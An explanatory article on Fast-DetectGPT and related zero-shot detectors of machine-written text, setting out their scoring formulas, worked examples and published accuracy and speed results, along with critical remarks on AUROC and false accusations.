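# Fast-DetectGPT: detecting machine-generated text by conditional probability curvature

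## Zero-shot detection and the DetectGPT method

Fast-DetectGPT is a method for judging whether a language model wrote a passage of text. Guangsheng Bao, Yanbin Zhao, Zhiyang Teng, Linyi Yang and Yue Zhang presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. It builds on DetectGPT, a method introduced by Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) in a paper of the same name. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) claims that the new method runs about 340 times faster and closes about 75% of the gap between DetectGPT's accuracy score and a perfect one. Zhang, the corresponding author, works on natural language processing at Westlake University in China. Bao and Yang were also at Westlake, while Zhao was at Shanghai Polytechnic University and Teng was at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

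### Scores, thresholds and false accusations

A detector takes in a passage and returns a score, which is higher the more machine-like the passage looks. The user picks a threshold and flags every passage that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more machine-written text but also wrongly flags more human-written text. The share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags is its false positive rate.

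Most papers in the field report a detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random machine-written text above a random human-written one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. A detector below 0.5 tends to score human-written text higher than machine-written text. Fast-DetectGPT claims a 75% relative improvement in AUROC, which is the gain divided by the difference between the old score and 1.0. On this measure, going from 0.90 to 0.95 is a 50% improvement, so small absolute gains near the top of the scale look large.

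AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use in practice. Suppose detectors A and B each score 100 human-written and 100 machine-written passages. Detector A scores 95 of the human passages below every machine passage and the other five, perhaps legal boilerplate, above every machine passage. A random machine passage then outscores a random human one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. But to flag at most one human passage, the user has to set the threshold above four of those five, where detector A catches no machine text. Detector B scores 90 machine passages above every human one and the other ten in the middle of the human range, where each outscores half of the human passages. Its AUROC is also 0.95 (0.90 plus half of 0.10), but at a 1% false positive rate it catches 90 of the 100 machine passages.

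Real detectors with similar AUROCs can also differ widely at low false positive rates. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) measured AUROCs on unaltered text of 0.874 for RADAR, a classifier trained on examples, and 0.854 for Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models. But with thresholds set to flag 1% of human documents, RADAR caught 24% of the machine text and Binoculars caught 74%. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) also describes this pattern.

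Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, rank the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate above AUROC because false accusations are harmful in schools, science and workplaces. Even at that rate, a university that checks a thousand honest essays would wrongly accuse about ten of their writers.

### Trained classifiers and zero-shot detectors

One way to build a detector is to train a classifier on examples of human and machine text. OpenAI did this for GPT-2 by fine-tuning a smaller language model, RoBERTa, on millions of GPT-2 samples. Such classifiers do very well on text that resembles their training data. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) fine-tuned five of them, and all five reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 on held-out text from the same collection as the training examples. All five did worse on a collection with a different generator and a different style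 of answer.

Trained detectors can wrongly flag many more human texts when those texts differ from their training data. Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, trained a classifier on RAID, a large benchmark that covers eight kinds of text. It wrongly flagged 11.8% of the human texts in RAID and 45.7% of those in a separate collection of academic abstracts. A classifier learns whatever separates human from machine text in its training set, and some of those differences don't hold in other texts. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) links weaker performance on new data to shifts in features such as pronoun use and verb tense, though the features that matter vary between detectors.

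A zero-shot detector is not trained on examples of machine-written text. It runs an existing language model over the passage and computes a statistic from that model's predictions. This is attractive because the statistic is not tied to a particular topic or generator. Mitchell and colleagues found that OpenAI's classifiers roughly matched DetectGPT on English news but did much worse on medical writing and failed on German, while DetectGPT did almost as well on German as on English.

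Bao and colleagues call zero-shot detectors "immune to domain-specific degradation", which is too strong. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on Chinese text from five domains, reports an average interquartile range in AUROC of 0.18 for zero-shot detectors and 0.31 for trained ones. Zero-shot scores therefore vary less between domains, but they still vary. Sandhan and colleagues also found that zero-shot methods depend heavily on which language model does the scoring, so much of the problem of fit moves from the training set to the choice of model.

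### What a language model's probabilities offer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a sentence begins "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", and a good model should assign a high probability to "blue" or "clear" and a very low one to "refrigerator".

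The chain rule gives the probability of a passage as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the product is 0.0005. Longer passages can have products too small for a computer to represent. Four hundred tokens at 0.1 each give 10 to the power of −400, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The four tokens above have natural logs of about −0.69, −1.61, −2.30 and −3.00, which sum to −7.60, and the 400-token passage comes to about −921. The closer a passage's log probability is to zero, the more predictable the passage is to the model.

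The oldest zero-shot scores come straight from these numbers:

- Likelihood is the average log probability of the passage's tokens. A language model writes by drawing from its own predictions, so its text tends to score high.
- Log-rank uses positions in place of probabilities. At each point the detector lists all possible tokens from most to least probable, finds where the actual token stands, and takes the log of that rank. A low average suggests a machine. The log keeps one very odd word from swamping everything else.
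- Entropy measures how spread out the model's prediction is at each position, whichever token the writer then chose. It is low where the model is confident and high where many continuations look about equally good.

Mitchell and colleagues compared these scores on text from five open models with between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters. For news articles, the average AUROC was 0.83 for likelihood, 0.87 for log-rank and 0.57 for entropy. For short stories, likelihood and log-rank rose to about 0.95, while entropy fell to 0.38. Earlier researchers had expected machine text to have low entropy, but Mitchell and colleagues more often found it to be high, so they counted high entropy as the sign of a machine. In the short stories, however, the human text tended to have higher entropy. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) reports similar averages over nine pairings of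 dataset and generator, with 0.871 for likelihood, 0.893 for log-rank and 0.650 for entropy.

Likelihood is an imperfect sign of authorship because some subjects are more predictable than others. A routine weather report by a human may well get a higher log probability than a strange poem by a machine. A single threshold on log probability therefore sorts passages partly by subject and style, not just by author.

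All of these scores depend on which model supplies the probabilities. In the white-box setting, the detector can score the passage with the source model, meaning the model that wrote the text if any model did. An online service that returns the model's log probabilities is enough, so access to its weights or design details is unnecessary. In the black-box setting, the source model is unknown or unavailable, so another model must score the passage. Bao and colleagues hope that language models share characteristic features because they all learned from vast amounts of human writing. The black-box setting is closer to what teachers and editors face, since they are not told which model, if any, wrote an essay.

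### How DetectGPT works

DetectGPT tests whether a passage's log probability is high compared with that of passages with roughly the same meaning, rather than high in general. The procedure has three steps.

1. Rewrite. The program deletes random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, and T5, a model designed to fill in blanks, supplies replacements. It does this about 100 times, starting from the original each time.
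2. Score. The scoring model computes the log probability of the original and of every rewrite.
3. Compare. The program subtracts the average log probability of the rewrites from that of the original.

With x for the original passage, r₁ to rₖ for the rewrites and p for the probability under the scoring model, the difference is

d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) × [log p(r₁) + log p(r₂) + … + log p(rₖ)]

DetectGPT then divides d(x) by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities and flags the passage if the result exceeds the threshold. Dividing by the standard deviation typically added about 0.02 to the AUROC. In an invented example, a machine-written passage has a log probability of −310, and its rewrites average −330 with a standard deviation of 8. The difference is 20, so the score is 2.5. A human passage at −360, whose rewrites average −361 with the same standard deviation, scores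 about 0.1. The human passage scores low because rewording it barely changed its log probability, not because its log probability was lower to begin with.

A model tends to generate tokens to which it assigns high probability, so a passage it generates tends to sit near a local peak in the model's probability, and most of the changes T5 makes to the wording lower that probability. A human writer chooses words for other reasons, so a replacement may raise the probability as easily as lower it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore predicted that d(x) would be large and positive for machine text and would tend towards zero for human text. They tested this on 500 news articles and on machine-written articles that began with the same 30 tokens as the news articles, and found that the two distributions of d(x) were distinct.

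The word "curvature" in the titles of both papers comes from a mathematical reading of d(x). Write f(x) for log p(x), and imagine passages as points in a continuous space of meanings, where a small step z is a slight edit. The expression f(x+z) + f(x−z) − 2f(x) approximates how sharply f bends along the direction z, and it is negative at a peak. Averaging over random directions estimates the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the function's second derivatives. If steps in opposite directions are equally likely, the formula simplifies to

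−½ × trace of the Hessian ≈ f(x) − average of f(x+z)

and the right-hand side has the same form as d(x). Real text is not continuous, so this is an interpretation and not a proof. It does imply that the rewrites should be sensible text, because random damage would lower the probability of any passage, whoever wrote it. The experiments agree: random replacement words worked poorly, and larger T5 models gave better detection.

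In the white-box setting, DetectGPT had the best AUROC in 14 of 15 combinations of source model and type of text. Its advantage was large for news (0.97 on average, against 0.87 for log-rank) and almost zero for stories, where log-rank already reached 0.96. Detection got worse when the scoring model was different from the source model. Among the three models that Mitchell and colleagues tried in every pairing, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better than GPT-J at scoring text from other models, although GPT-J is the largest of the three.

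### The cost of the rewrites

DetectGPT needs many rewrites to be reliable. Its accuracy kept improving up to about 100 rewrites, each of which requires one run of T5 and one of the scoring model.

In practice, the scoring model has to process the whole passage again for each of the hundred rewrites. A rewrite leaves about 85% of the words unchanged, but every token after the first edit needs a new probability, because each token's probability depends on everything before it. For example, if "doctor" is changed to "carpenter" in "The doctor reached for her stethoscope", the word "stethoscope" becomes far less likely. The edits fall at random throughout the passage, so the first one usually comes early. The rewrites also differ from one another, so the work done on one is of little use for the next. Each run costs money when the model is behind a paid service, which is why Mitchell and colleagues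 cut their test sets from 500 examples to 150 for the largest models.

The DetectGPT paper names the method's heavy computation as a limitation and suggests that a more efficient estimate of the curvature might reduce it. Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) used fewer rewrites in *Efficient Detection of LLM-generated Texts with a Bayesian Surrogate Model*. They report that with two or three queries to the scoring model they could outperform DetectGPT with 200 on text from the LLaMA family of models. Bao and colleagues removed the rewrites in Fast-DetectGPT, which compares each token of the original passage with the alternatives that a model predicts at the same point.

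## How Fast-DetectGPT computes its score

Fast-DetectGPT is based on the hypothesis that language models and people choose words differently. Bao and colleagues argue that a model favors tokens that are statistically probable in context because it learned from an enormous body of human writing, while an individual person chooses words to express a meaning, without this preference. If this is right, the tokens in a machine-written passage should be more probable than the usual alternatives at the same points, while those in a human passage should be about as probable as the alternatives.

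### Drawing alternatives one position at a time

Fast-DetectGPT compares a passage's tokens with alternatives supplied by a sampling model. A scoring model assigns probabilities to both sets of tokens. The same model can do the sampling and the scoring.

Write x for the passage, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on for its tokens, and x̃ for a set of alternatives with one token per position. Bao and colleagues define the conditional probability function as

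p(x̃ | x) = p(x̃₁) × p(x̃₂ | x₁) × p(x̃₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The sampling model chooses each alternative token based only on the original tokens before it. In "The doctor reached for her stethoscope", it might sample "carpenter" as an alternative to "doctor" and "phone" as an alternative to "stethoscope". The probability of "phone" is its probability after "The doctor reached for her", so "carpenter" has no effect on it. A full set of alternatives can therefore read as nonsense, and p(x̃ | x) is not the probability that a model would generate that string. But if the alternatives are the passage's own tokens, p(x̃ | x) equals p(x), the ordinary probability of the passage.

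This independence saves computation. One model pass over a passage gives a table of probabilities, with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. DetectGPT can't reuse this table because its rewrites change the context, but Fast-DetectGPT keeps the context fixed. It draws each alternative token at random from a row, weighted by probability, and scores it by looking up its probability in the table. Ten thousand sets of alternatives therefore need no more model passes than one set does. If the sampling and scoring models differ, there are two tables and two passes, and the models must share a vocabulary so that each alternative has an entry in both tables.

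### The algorithm and the exact formulas

With q for the probabilities of the sampling model and p for those of the scoring model, the algorithm has four steps.

1. Run the model or models over the passage once.
2. Draw 10,000 alternatives at each position from q. This gives 10,000 sets.
3. Add up the log probabilities under p for each set, and take the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the 10,000 totals.
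4. Compute the score and flag the passage if it exceeds the threshold.

The score, which Bao and colleagues call the conditional probability curvature, is

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

The score is the number of standard deviations by which the passage's log probability exceeds the average for the alternatives. Dividing by the standard deviation, σ, puts passages on a common scale, since the alternatives' log probabilities vary much more for some passages than for others.

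The sampling turns out to be unnecessary. Since the table already holds the probability of every possible alternative, a program can compute the mean and variance at each position exactly. For position j, with the sums running over every token t in the vocabulary,

μⱼ = Σ q(t | earlier tokens) × log p(t | earlier tokens)

σⱼ² = Σ q(t | earlier tokens) × [log p(t | earlier tokens)]² − μⱼ²

The mean for the passage is the sum of the μⱼ. The variance is the sum of the σⱼ², because the draws at different positions are independent, and σ is its square root. *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same score, gives an example in which a model assigns probabilities of 0.37 to "Joe", 0.24 to "Biden" and 0.11 to "Donald" after the word "President". These three words contribute 0.37 × log 0.37 + 0.24 × log 0.24 + 0.11 × log 0.11 ≈ −0.95 to μ₂, and the rest of the vocabulary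 contributes the remaining terms. In the original experiments, the exact formulas gave almost the same accuracy as 10,000 samples and ran about 10% faster.

### A worked example

Suppose that a passage has 25 positions, and that at each one the model offers just three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One model does both the sampling and the scoring. The natural logs are −0.693, −1.204 and −1.609, so

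μⱼ = 0.5 × (−0.693) + 0.3 × (−1.204) + 0.2 × (−1.609) = −1.030

and σⱼ² works out at 0.133. Over 25 positions, μ is −25.74 and σ is the square root of 3.32, or 1.82.

One text uses the most likely token 20 times, the middle one 4 times and the least likely once. Its log probability is −20.29, which is 5.45 above the mean, so its score is about 3.0. Another text uses the three tokens 12, 8 and 5 times. Its log probability is −26.00 and its score is about −0.1. These scores are close to the typical values Bao and colleagues report, which are near 3 for machine text and near 0 for human text.

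The score also depends on length. If the first text were four times as long, with tokens in the same proportions, the numerator would be four times as large but σ would only double, so the score would be about 6. A long machine-written passage therefore exceeds a fixed threshold more easily than a short one with the same proportions.

### Why a model's own text can average zero

The hypothesis runs into a difficulty when a model writes a passage by drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose the same model also does the sampling and scoring. At every position, the passage's token and the alternatives then come from the same distribution, so the expected log probability of the passage's token is exactly μⱼ, whatever came before it. The expected difference at each position is therefore zero, and so is the expected numerator for the whole passage. The same holds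 with a different scoring model, provided that the sampling model wrote the text.

In the worked example, pure sampling from the model would produce the three tokens 12.5, 7.5 and 5 times on average, almost exactly the mix in the text that scored −0.1. So pure sampling also produces scores near zero, which Bao and colleagues associate with human writers.

In *AdaDetectGPT*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply a learned transformation to the log probabilities before computing a score of the same form. Without the transformation, their detector is Fast-DetectGPT with one model. They show that, under certain conditions, the score of text sampled from the model approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 as the text gets longer. This lets them choose a threshold by the share of machine text they are willing to miss. To miss 5%, they would flag everything above −1.64.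 But that threshold is useful only if human text scores well below zero. If human scores clustered around zero, as Bao and colleagues found, it would flag most human writing.

Detection requires only that machine text score higher than human text, not that it score above zero. A human score near zero means that the writer's tokens are, on average, about as probable as tokens sampled from the model. It doesn't show that people disregard probability. In the worked example, a writer who disregarded probability would use the three tokens equally often and score about −1.9 on average.

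Machine scores near 3 need some other cause, and one candidate is decoding, the rule by which a program turns a model's predictions into text. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) describes three common methods that favour probable tokens:

- Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens.
- Nucleus or top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen share, and drops the rest.
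- A temperature below 1 shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones.

In the worked example, top-k sampling with k = 2 would remove the token with probability 0.2 and raise the other two to 0.625 and 0.375. If the detector still used the original probabilities, the average score would rise from zero to about 2.0, while a temperature of 0.8 would raise it to about 0.4. Mitchell and colleagues also note that top-k and top-p sampling both increase the average log likelihood of a model's text. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019) compared the three methods on GPT-2 and found that top-k text, which has a surplus of likely words, was the easiest for classifiers to detect but hard for people to spot.

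Decoding settings can also make machine text harder to detect. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, which can push the model towards tokens it would otherwise be unlikely to choose. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) tested 37 decoding configurations and found that tuning this penalty alone could lower AUROC from near-perfect "down to null".

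It is unclear how far decoding explains the scores near 3. Bao and colleagues set the temperature to 0.8 for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which favours probable tokens, but the paper doesn't give the settings for the open models in its main tests. A modified copy of Bao's script for generating test texts, *subnet32-llm-detector / scripts /data_builder.py*, uses the software library's defaults for top-k, top-p and temperature unless the user sets them, but it doesn't list those defaults. A separate option turns off truncation and sets the temperature to 1, which suggests that the defaults may be different. This is weak evidence about the original experiments, because the copy includes datasets and models that those experiments didn't use, and the option may have been added later.

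A mismatch between models is another possible cause. The zero result doesn't apply when the sampling model didn't write the text, as with ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose passages Bao and colleagues scored with smaller open models. They suggest, but didn't test, that ChatGPT's text was easier to detect than GPT-3's because instruction tuning and training on human feedback may skew a model towards high-probability tokens.

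### Likelihood plus entropy

When one model does both jobs, the numerator of the score is the sum of two much older detection scores. The entropy of a prediction is the average of −log p over the tokens the model might choose, which is exactly −μⱼ. So

log p(x) − μ = log p(x) + total entropy

The first term is the passage's log likelihood. Entropy alone detects machine-generated text poorly, and Bao and colleagues say they didn't expect adding it to likelihood to work so well.

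Entropy measures how uncertain the model is at each position, which gives a baseline for judging the log probability of the chosen token. Suppose the model gives 50 tokens a probability of 0.02 each. Whichever one the writer chooses has a log probability of −3.91, which is also the expected value (the negative of the entropy), so the difference is zero. At another position, the model gives one token 0.9 and another 0.1, and the writer chooses the second. Its log probability is −2.30, but the expected value is −0.33, so the difference is −1.98. The second choice is more unusual relative to the model's predictions, even though its log probability is higher.

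Subtracting the expected value removes much of the variation that comes from the context rather than the writer. Bao and colleagues measured this on news articles written by ChatGPT. The standard deviation of the log likelihood across tokens was 2.19 on average, and adding the entropy reduced it to 1.63. The entropy's own standard deviation was 1.61. Together, these figures imply a correlation of roughly −0.7 between log likelihood and entropy, so where the model is unsure, the token that follows usually has a low probability.

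This also partly solves the problem of the strange poem and the routine weather report. The poem's tokens have low probabilities, but the expected value at those points is low too, so a machine-written poem can still get a high score. The correction depends on how well calibrated the model's probabilities are. If the model assigns high probabilities to its top predictions in an unfamiliar kind of writing and those predictions are often wrong, the expected value will be too high and the score too low.

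### The ratio used by Binoculars

Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues presented in 2024, combines similar quantities as a ratio. It divides the passage's average negative log probability by the cross-entropy between two models' predictions, which is the average of −log p under one model for tokens drawn from the other. In the notation above, this is essentially

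B = log p(x) / μ

Both numbers are negative, so B is positive, and a low value suggests a machine. In the worked example, the text that scored 3.0 has a B of 0.79 and the text that scored −0.1 has a B of 1.01. (Binoculars uses two models, but the arithmetic is the same.)

If both detectors used the same models in the same roles, their scores would be related by

d = (1 − B) × |μ| / σ

A passage with B below 1 would always have d above 0, but the two scores could still rank passages differently because |μ| / σ varies between passages. This ratio grows with length, so a longer passage with the same mix of tokens would have a higher d but the same B. Binoculars also has no counterpart to σ, so it doesn't adjust for how widely the alternatives' log probabilities vary.

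### Why "curvature" is a loose name

The link between DetectGPT's score and curvature depends on the rewrites being small changes to the passage. Fast-DetectGPT also subtracts an average over alternatives from the passage's value, but its alternatives can replace every token at once, and they needn't preserve the passage's meaning or even form a sentence. The formula for d contains no derivative, and d is a standardised difference, or z-score.

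Bao and colleagues also describe a machine-written passage as the maximum of the conditional probability function, with positive curvature at that point. In calculus the curvature at a peak is negative, so "positive" here means only that the passage has a higher value than its alternatives. A typical machine passage also falls short of the maximum, which is reached when every token is the most likely one at its position. In the worked example, a text made of those tokens would score 4.6, well above the machine-like text's 3.0.

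## Tests of speed and accuracy on unaltered text

Bao and colleagues tested Fast-DetectGPT on six collections of human writing: news articles, Wikipedia passages, short stories, answers to biomedical questions, and English and German text from a translation dataset. For each human passage, a language model wrote a counterpart by continuing from the first 30 tokens or, for the biomedical answers, from the question alone. The human and machine passages therefore cover the same subjects, and a detector can't tell them apart by topic.

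The main white-box tests used news, Wikipedia passages and stories, with 500 machine-generated passages of each kind from each of five open models: GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, Bao and colleagues collected 150 passages each of news, stories and biomedical answers, and prompted the models to act as professional writers. They scored these passages in the black-box setting, with GPT-J as the sampling model and GPT-Neo as the scoring model.

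### Speed

The timing test used news articles from the five open models and one A100 graphics processor. DetectGPT took 79,113 seconds, or about 22 hours, even though it processed its 100 rewrites in ten batches. Fast-DetectGPT took 233 seconds, about 340 times faster. Neither figure includes loading the models. If the test covered 500 human and 500 machine articles for each of the five models, DetectGPT took about 16 seconds per article and Fast-DetectGPT about a twentieth of a second.

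Likelihood and log-rank also need only one model pass, so Fast-DetectGPT has no real speed advantage over these older scores. It is worth using instead of them only if it is more accurate.

### Accuracy and the 75% figure

The table gives average AUROCs from these tests. GPTZero is a commercial detector.

| Detector | Five open models (white-box) | ChatGPT (black-box) | GPT-4 (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
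| Likelihood | 0.868 | 0.936 | 0.821 |
| DetectGPT | 0.955 | 0.822 | 0.623 |
| GPTZero | not tested | 0.935 | 0.885 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.989 | 0.962 | 0.906 |

On the five open models, Fast-DetectGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.9887, compared with 0.9554 for DetectGPT. This gain of 3.3 points is 74.7% of the gap between DetectGPT and a perfect score. On ChatGPT and GPT-4 together, the average rose from 0.7225 to 0.9338, a much larger gain of 21 points but a similar share of the gap, at 76.1%.

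The 3.3-point gain also varied by type of text and by model. It was 6.8 points on Wikipedia passages but 1.3 on news and 1.9 on stories. It was half a point for GPT-2, the smallest of the five models, and 8 points for GPT-NeoX, the largest. On news generated by GPT-Neo, DetectGPT scored slightly higher.

The 21-point gain is large partly because DetectGPT did badly on ChatGPT and GPT-4, where plain likelihood beat it easily. Fast-DetectGPT beat likelihood by 2.5 points on ChatGPT and 8.5 on GPT-4, a relative improvement of about 45% across the two models, which is substantial but well below 76%.

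GPTZero did better than Fast-DetectGPT on news, scoring 0.995 against 0.991 on text from ChatGPT and 0.982 against 0.907 on text from GPT-4. Bao and colleagues suspect that GPTZero was trained mainly on news. Fast-DetectGPT still had a higher average because it was much better on stories and slightly better on biomedical answers. On text from the older GPT-3, GPTZero scored 0.504, about chance, while Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.870.

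*DetectZoo* (2026), which presents a toolkit for running many detectors, reports nearly the same AUROCs for Fast-DetectGPT as the original paper on the news and stories. But on the biomedical answers it reports 0.783 instead of 0.902 for ChatGPT and 0.690 instead of 0.850 for GPT-4, so the original biomedical results are less certain than the rest.

Bao and colleagues also report a black-box average of 0.968 for the five open models, with GPT-Neo as the scoring model throughout. But GPT-Neo is one of the five, so for a fifth of the machine text the scoring model was also the source model. Leaving out that case lowers the average to 0.960 and DetectGPT's average from 0.874 to 0.847, so the relative improvement stays at about 74%. A more serious limitation is that the models are closely related. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were all trained on the same collection of text, the Pile, and OPT's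 training data includes it.

Bao and colleagues report in their introduction that Fast-DetectGPT detects 80% of ChatGPT's text at a 1% false positive rate, but their later analysis of stories alone gives 87%. They don't explain the difference. The lower figure may cover all three kinds of text, and Fast-DetectGPT's highest AUROC on ChatGPT's text was for stories. The 87% also depends on very few human texts. With 150 human stories, a 1% false positive rate allows only one or two to be wrongly flagged, so one unusual story could noticeably shift the threshold. At a 10% false positive rate, the detector caught 98% of ChatGPT's stories and 89% of GPT-4's.

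### Which parts of the method matter

Bao and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or replace one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Dividing by the standard deviation added only 0.002 to Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC, compared with 0.017 for DetectGPT, so most of Fast-DetectGPT's accuracy comes from the numerator.

The choice of sampling model had a larger effect. In tests on text from GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, the source model always did the scoring. When it also did the sampling, the average AUROC was 0.9925. Using GPT-J for all the sampling raised this to 0.9945, and using GPT-2 lowered it to 0.9743. The lowest AUROC was 0.879, when GPT-2 did the sampling for Wikipedia passages generated by GPT-J. A poor sampling model can lower AUROC much more than a good one raises it, at least when the source model does the scoring.

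### Length, language and decoding

To test the effect of length, Bao and colleagues cut stories to set numbers of words. On GPT-4's stories, Fast-DetectGPT became steadily more accurate as the passages got longer, while DetectGPT got worse beyond 90 words. Because each comparison used passages cut to the same length, the tests don't show how many short passages would go undetected if a single threshold were applied to texts of mixed length.

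Fast-DetectGPT roughly matched trained classifiers on English news and the English translation data, and outperformed them by a wide margin on biomedical answers and German. In *Glimpse*, Bao and colleagues later tested the same GPT-J and GPT-Neo pair on ChatGPT's writing in six other languages. The AUROC averaged 0.925, ranging from 0.816 for Russian to 0.988 for Indonesian, and was 0.886 when they pooled the languages. Pooling makes the task harder because a human text in one language may score higher than a machine text in another.

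Bao and colleagues report that, when the source model did the scoring, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.992 for top-k sampling with k = 40, 0.998 for top-p sampling with p = 0.96, and above 0.999 for a temperature of 0.8. DetectGPT scored about 0.96 in all three cases. Stricter sampling settings made the text easier to detect, including for simpler scores. At a temperature of 0.6, likelihood reached 0.997 and log-rank 0.999, which left almost no room for Fast-DetectGPT to improve on them. The tests did not include text generated with a repetition penalty, which is harder to detect.

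The paper does not state the decoding settings for its main tests, but the open models probably drew from a somewhat wider range of tokens there than when k was 40, because Likelihood's average AUROC was lower (0.868, compared with 0.895). The main tests may still have used mild truncation, which is one possible reason why machine text scored near 3.

### The choice of scoring model

Bao and colleagues ran further black-box tests on four open models, BLOOM, OPT-13B, Llama and Llama 2, with GPT-J and GPT-Neo as the fixed pair. The average AUROC was 0.870, compared with 0.963 when each model scored its own text. On news written by Llama 2, it was 0.697, barely above DetectGPT's 0.685. When Llama 2 scored the same news, the AUROC was 0.935, so the main problem was the choice of GPT-J and GPT-Neo. Bao and colleagues suspect that GPT-Neo's training data has little in common with that of the models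 whose text was harder to detect.

Newer scoring models did not solve this when Bao and colleagues tested them in *Glimpse* on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They pooled news, stories and biomedical answers and averaged the AUROC over the five source models. The original pair scored 0.906, while Llama 3 8B scored 0.787, Qwen2.5 7B 0.746 and Phi-2 0.679. All three newer models did worse than plain likelihood under GPT-Neo, which scored 0.837.

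This comparison isn't quite fair, because each newer model did both the sampling and the scoring, while GPT-J and GPT-Neo each did one. In the earlier tests on GPT-3, replacing the GPT-J and GPT-Neo pair with GPT-J alone lowered the AUROC by 0.018, far less than the gap of 0.119 between the original pair and Llama 3. But newer models may depend more on pairing. Zhou and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT with two versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, using the base model for sampling and the instruction-tuned one for scoring. The average AUROC was 0.957 on text from GPT-4o and 0.944 on text from Claude 3.5 Haiku. These tests used different texts, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but they show that newer open models can work well in a suitable pair.

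### Estimating a proprietary model's predictions

Another option is to score with a powerful proprietary model, but Fast-DetectGPT needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and commercial services return only a few. *Glimpse* estimates the rest. At each position, the service returns the probabilities of the passage's own token and of the few most likely tokens, five by default. The mean and variance depend only on the list of probabilities, not on which token has which, so Bao and colleagues need to estimate only how the remaining probability is spread over the lower ranks.

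Their simplest method assumes that each lower rank has a fixed fraction λ of the probability of the rank above. If K is the number of known top probabilities, p_K the smallest of them, and r the probability left over, then

λ ≈ r / (p_K + r)

After "President", the three most likely words had probabilities of 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11, which leaves 0.28 for all other words. λ is therefore 0.28 / 0.39, or about 0.72, and the next ranks get 0.079, 0.057 and so on until the total reaches 1. The known words contribute −0.95 to the expected log probability and the estimated ones contribute another −0.95, for a total of −1.90. "Joe" has a log probability of −0.99, which is 0.91 above the expected value. Without the estimated part, it would appear slightly below the expected value.

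Bao and colleagues also tried a distribution based on Zipf's law, which describes how word frequencies fall with rank, and a small neural network trained on GPT-Neo's predictions. All three methods gave similar results. With GPT-3.5 as the scoring model and the simplest method, the average AUROC over the same five source models was 0.954, compared with 0.906 for the original open pair. The largest gain was on text from Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 0.807 to 0.924. GPT-4 averaged 0.955, about the same as GPT-3.5. Babbage, an OpenAI model with only 1.3 billion parameters, reached 0.919, so size alone doesn't explain why these scoring models did well.

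*Glimpse* requires a service that returns probabilities for text the user submits. OpenAI's Completions API could do this, and the experiments used it through Microsoft's Azure platform. A chat service that returns probabilities only for its own replies won't do. In the announcement *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI labelled the Completions API "legacy" and said that it had no plans to release new models on it. The models that *Glimpse* used have since been disappearing:

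- A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Deprecation notice*, gives September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for Babbage, Davinci and the instruction-following version of GPT-3.5, the three replacements for OpenAI's older completion models.
- Microsoft's *Model retirements* gives November 11, 2025 as the retirement date for one of the two GPT-3.5 versions in the *Glimpse* experiments.
- Microsoft's *Legacy models* also lists Babbage and Davinci.

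If the companies kept to these dates, most of the published *Glimpse* setups no longer work. The method could still run on any other service that returns the necessary probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware already has the full distribution and doesn't need to estimate it.

### Learning a better score from human text

AdaDetectGPT, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in October 2025, changes the score instead of the scoring model. Fast-DetectGPT compares average log probabilities, so it can miss differences that leave the average unchanged. In the earlier example, a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a writer uses them 59%, 10% and 31% of the time, the writer's text has almost the same average log probability as text sampled from the model. Both therefore score about zero, although the writer uses the middle token only a third as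 often as the model does.

Zhou and colleagues address this with their learned transformation, a curve called a witness function. In the example, a curve that gives the middle token a value of 1 and the others 0 would average 0.3 for the model's text and 0.1 for the writer's. AdaDetectGPT learns the curve's shape from human-written passages and the model's predictions at each point in them. It needs no examples of machine text, so it still counts as a zero-shot detector, and fitting the curve usually takes less than a minute.

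Its statistical guarantee is that, under certain conditions, the threshold rule described earlier misses at most about the chosen share of long machine passages. The user can't set the false positive rate in the same way. Zhou and colleagues prove only that, with enough human training text, the learned curve wrongly flags few more human passages than the best available curve would, so it may still flag many if the best curve does. Neither guarantee applies in the black-box setting.

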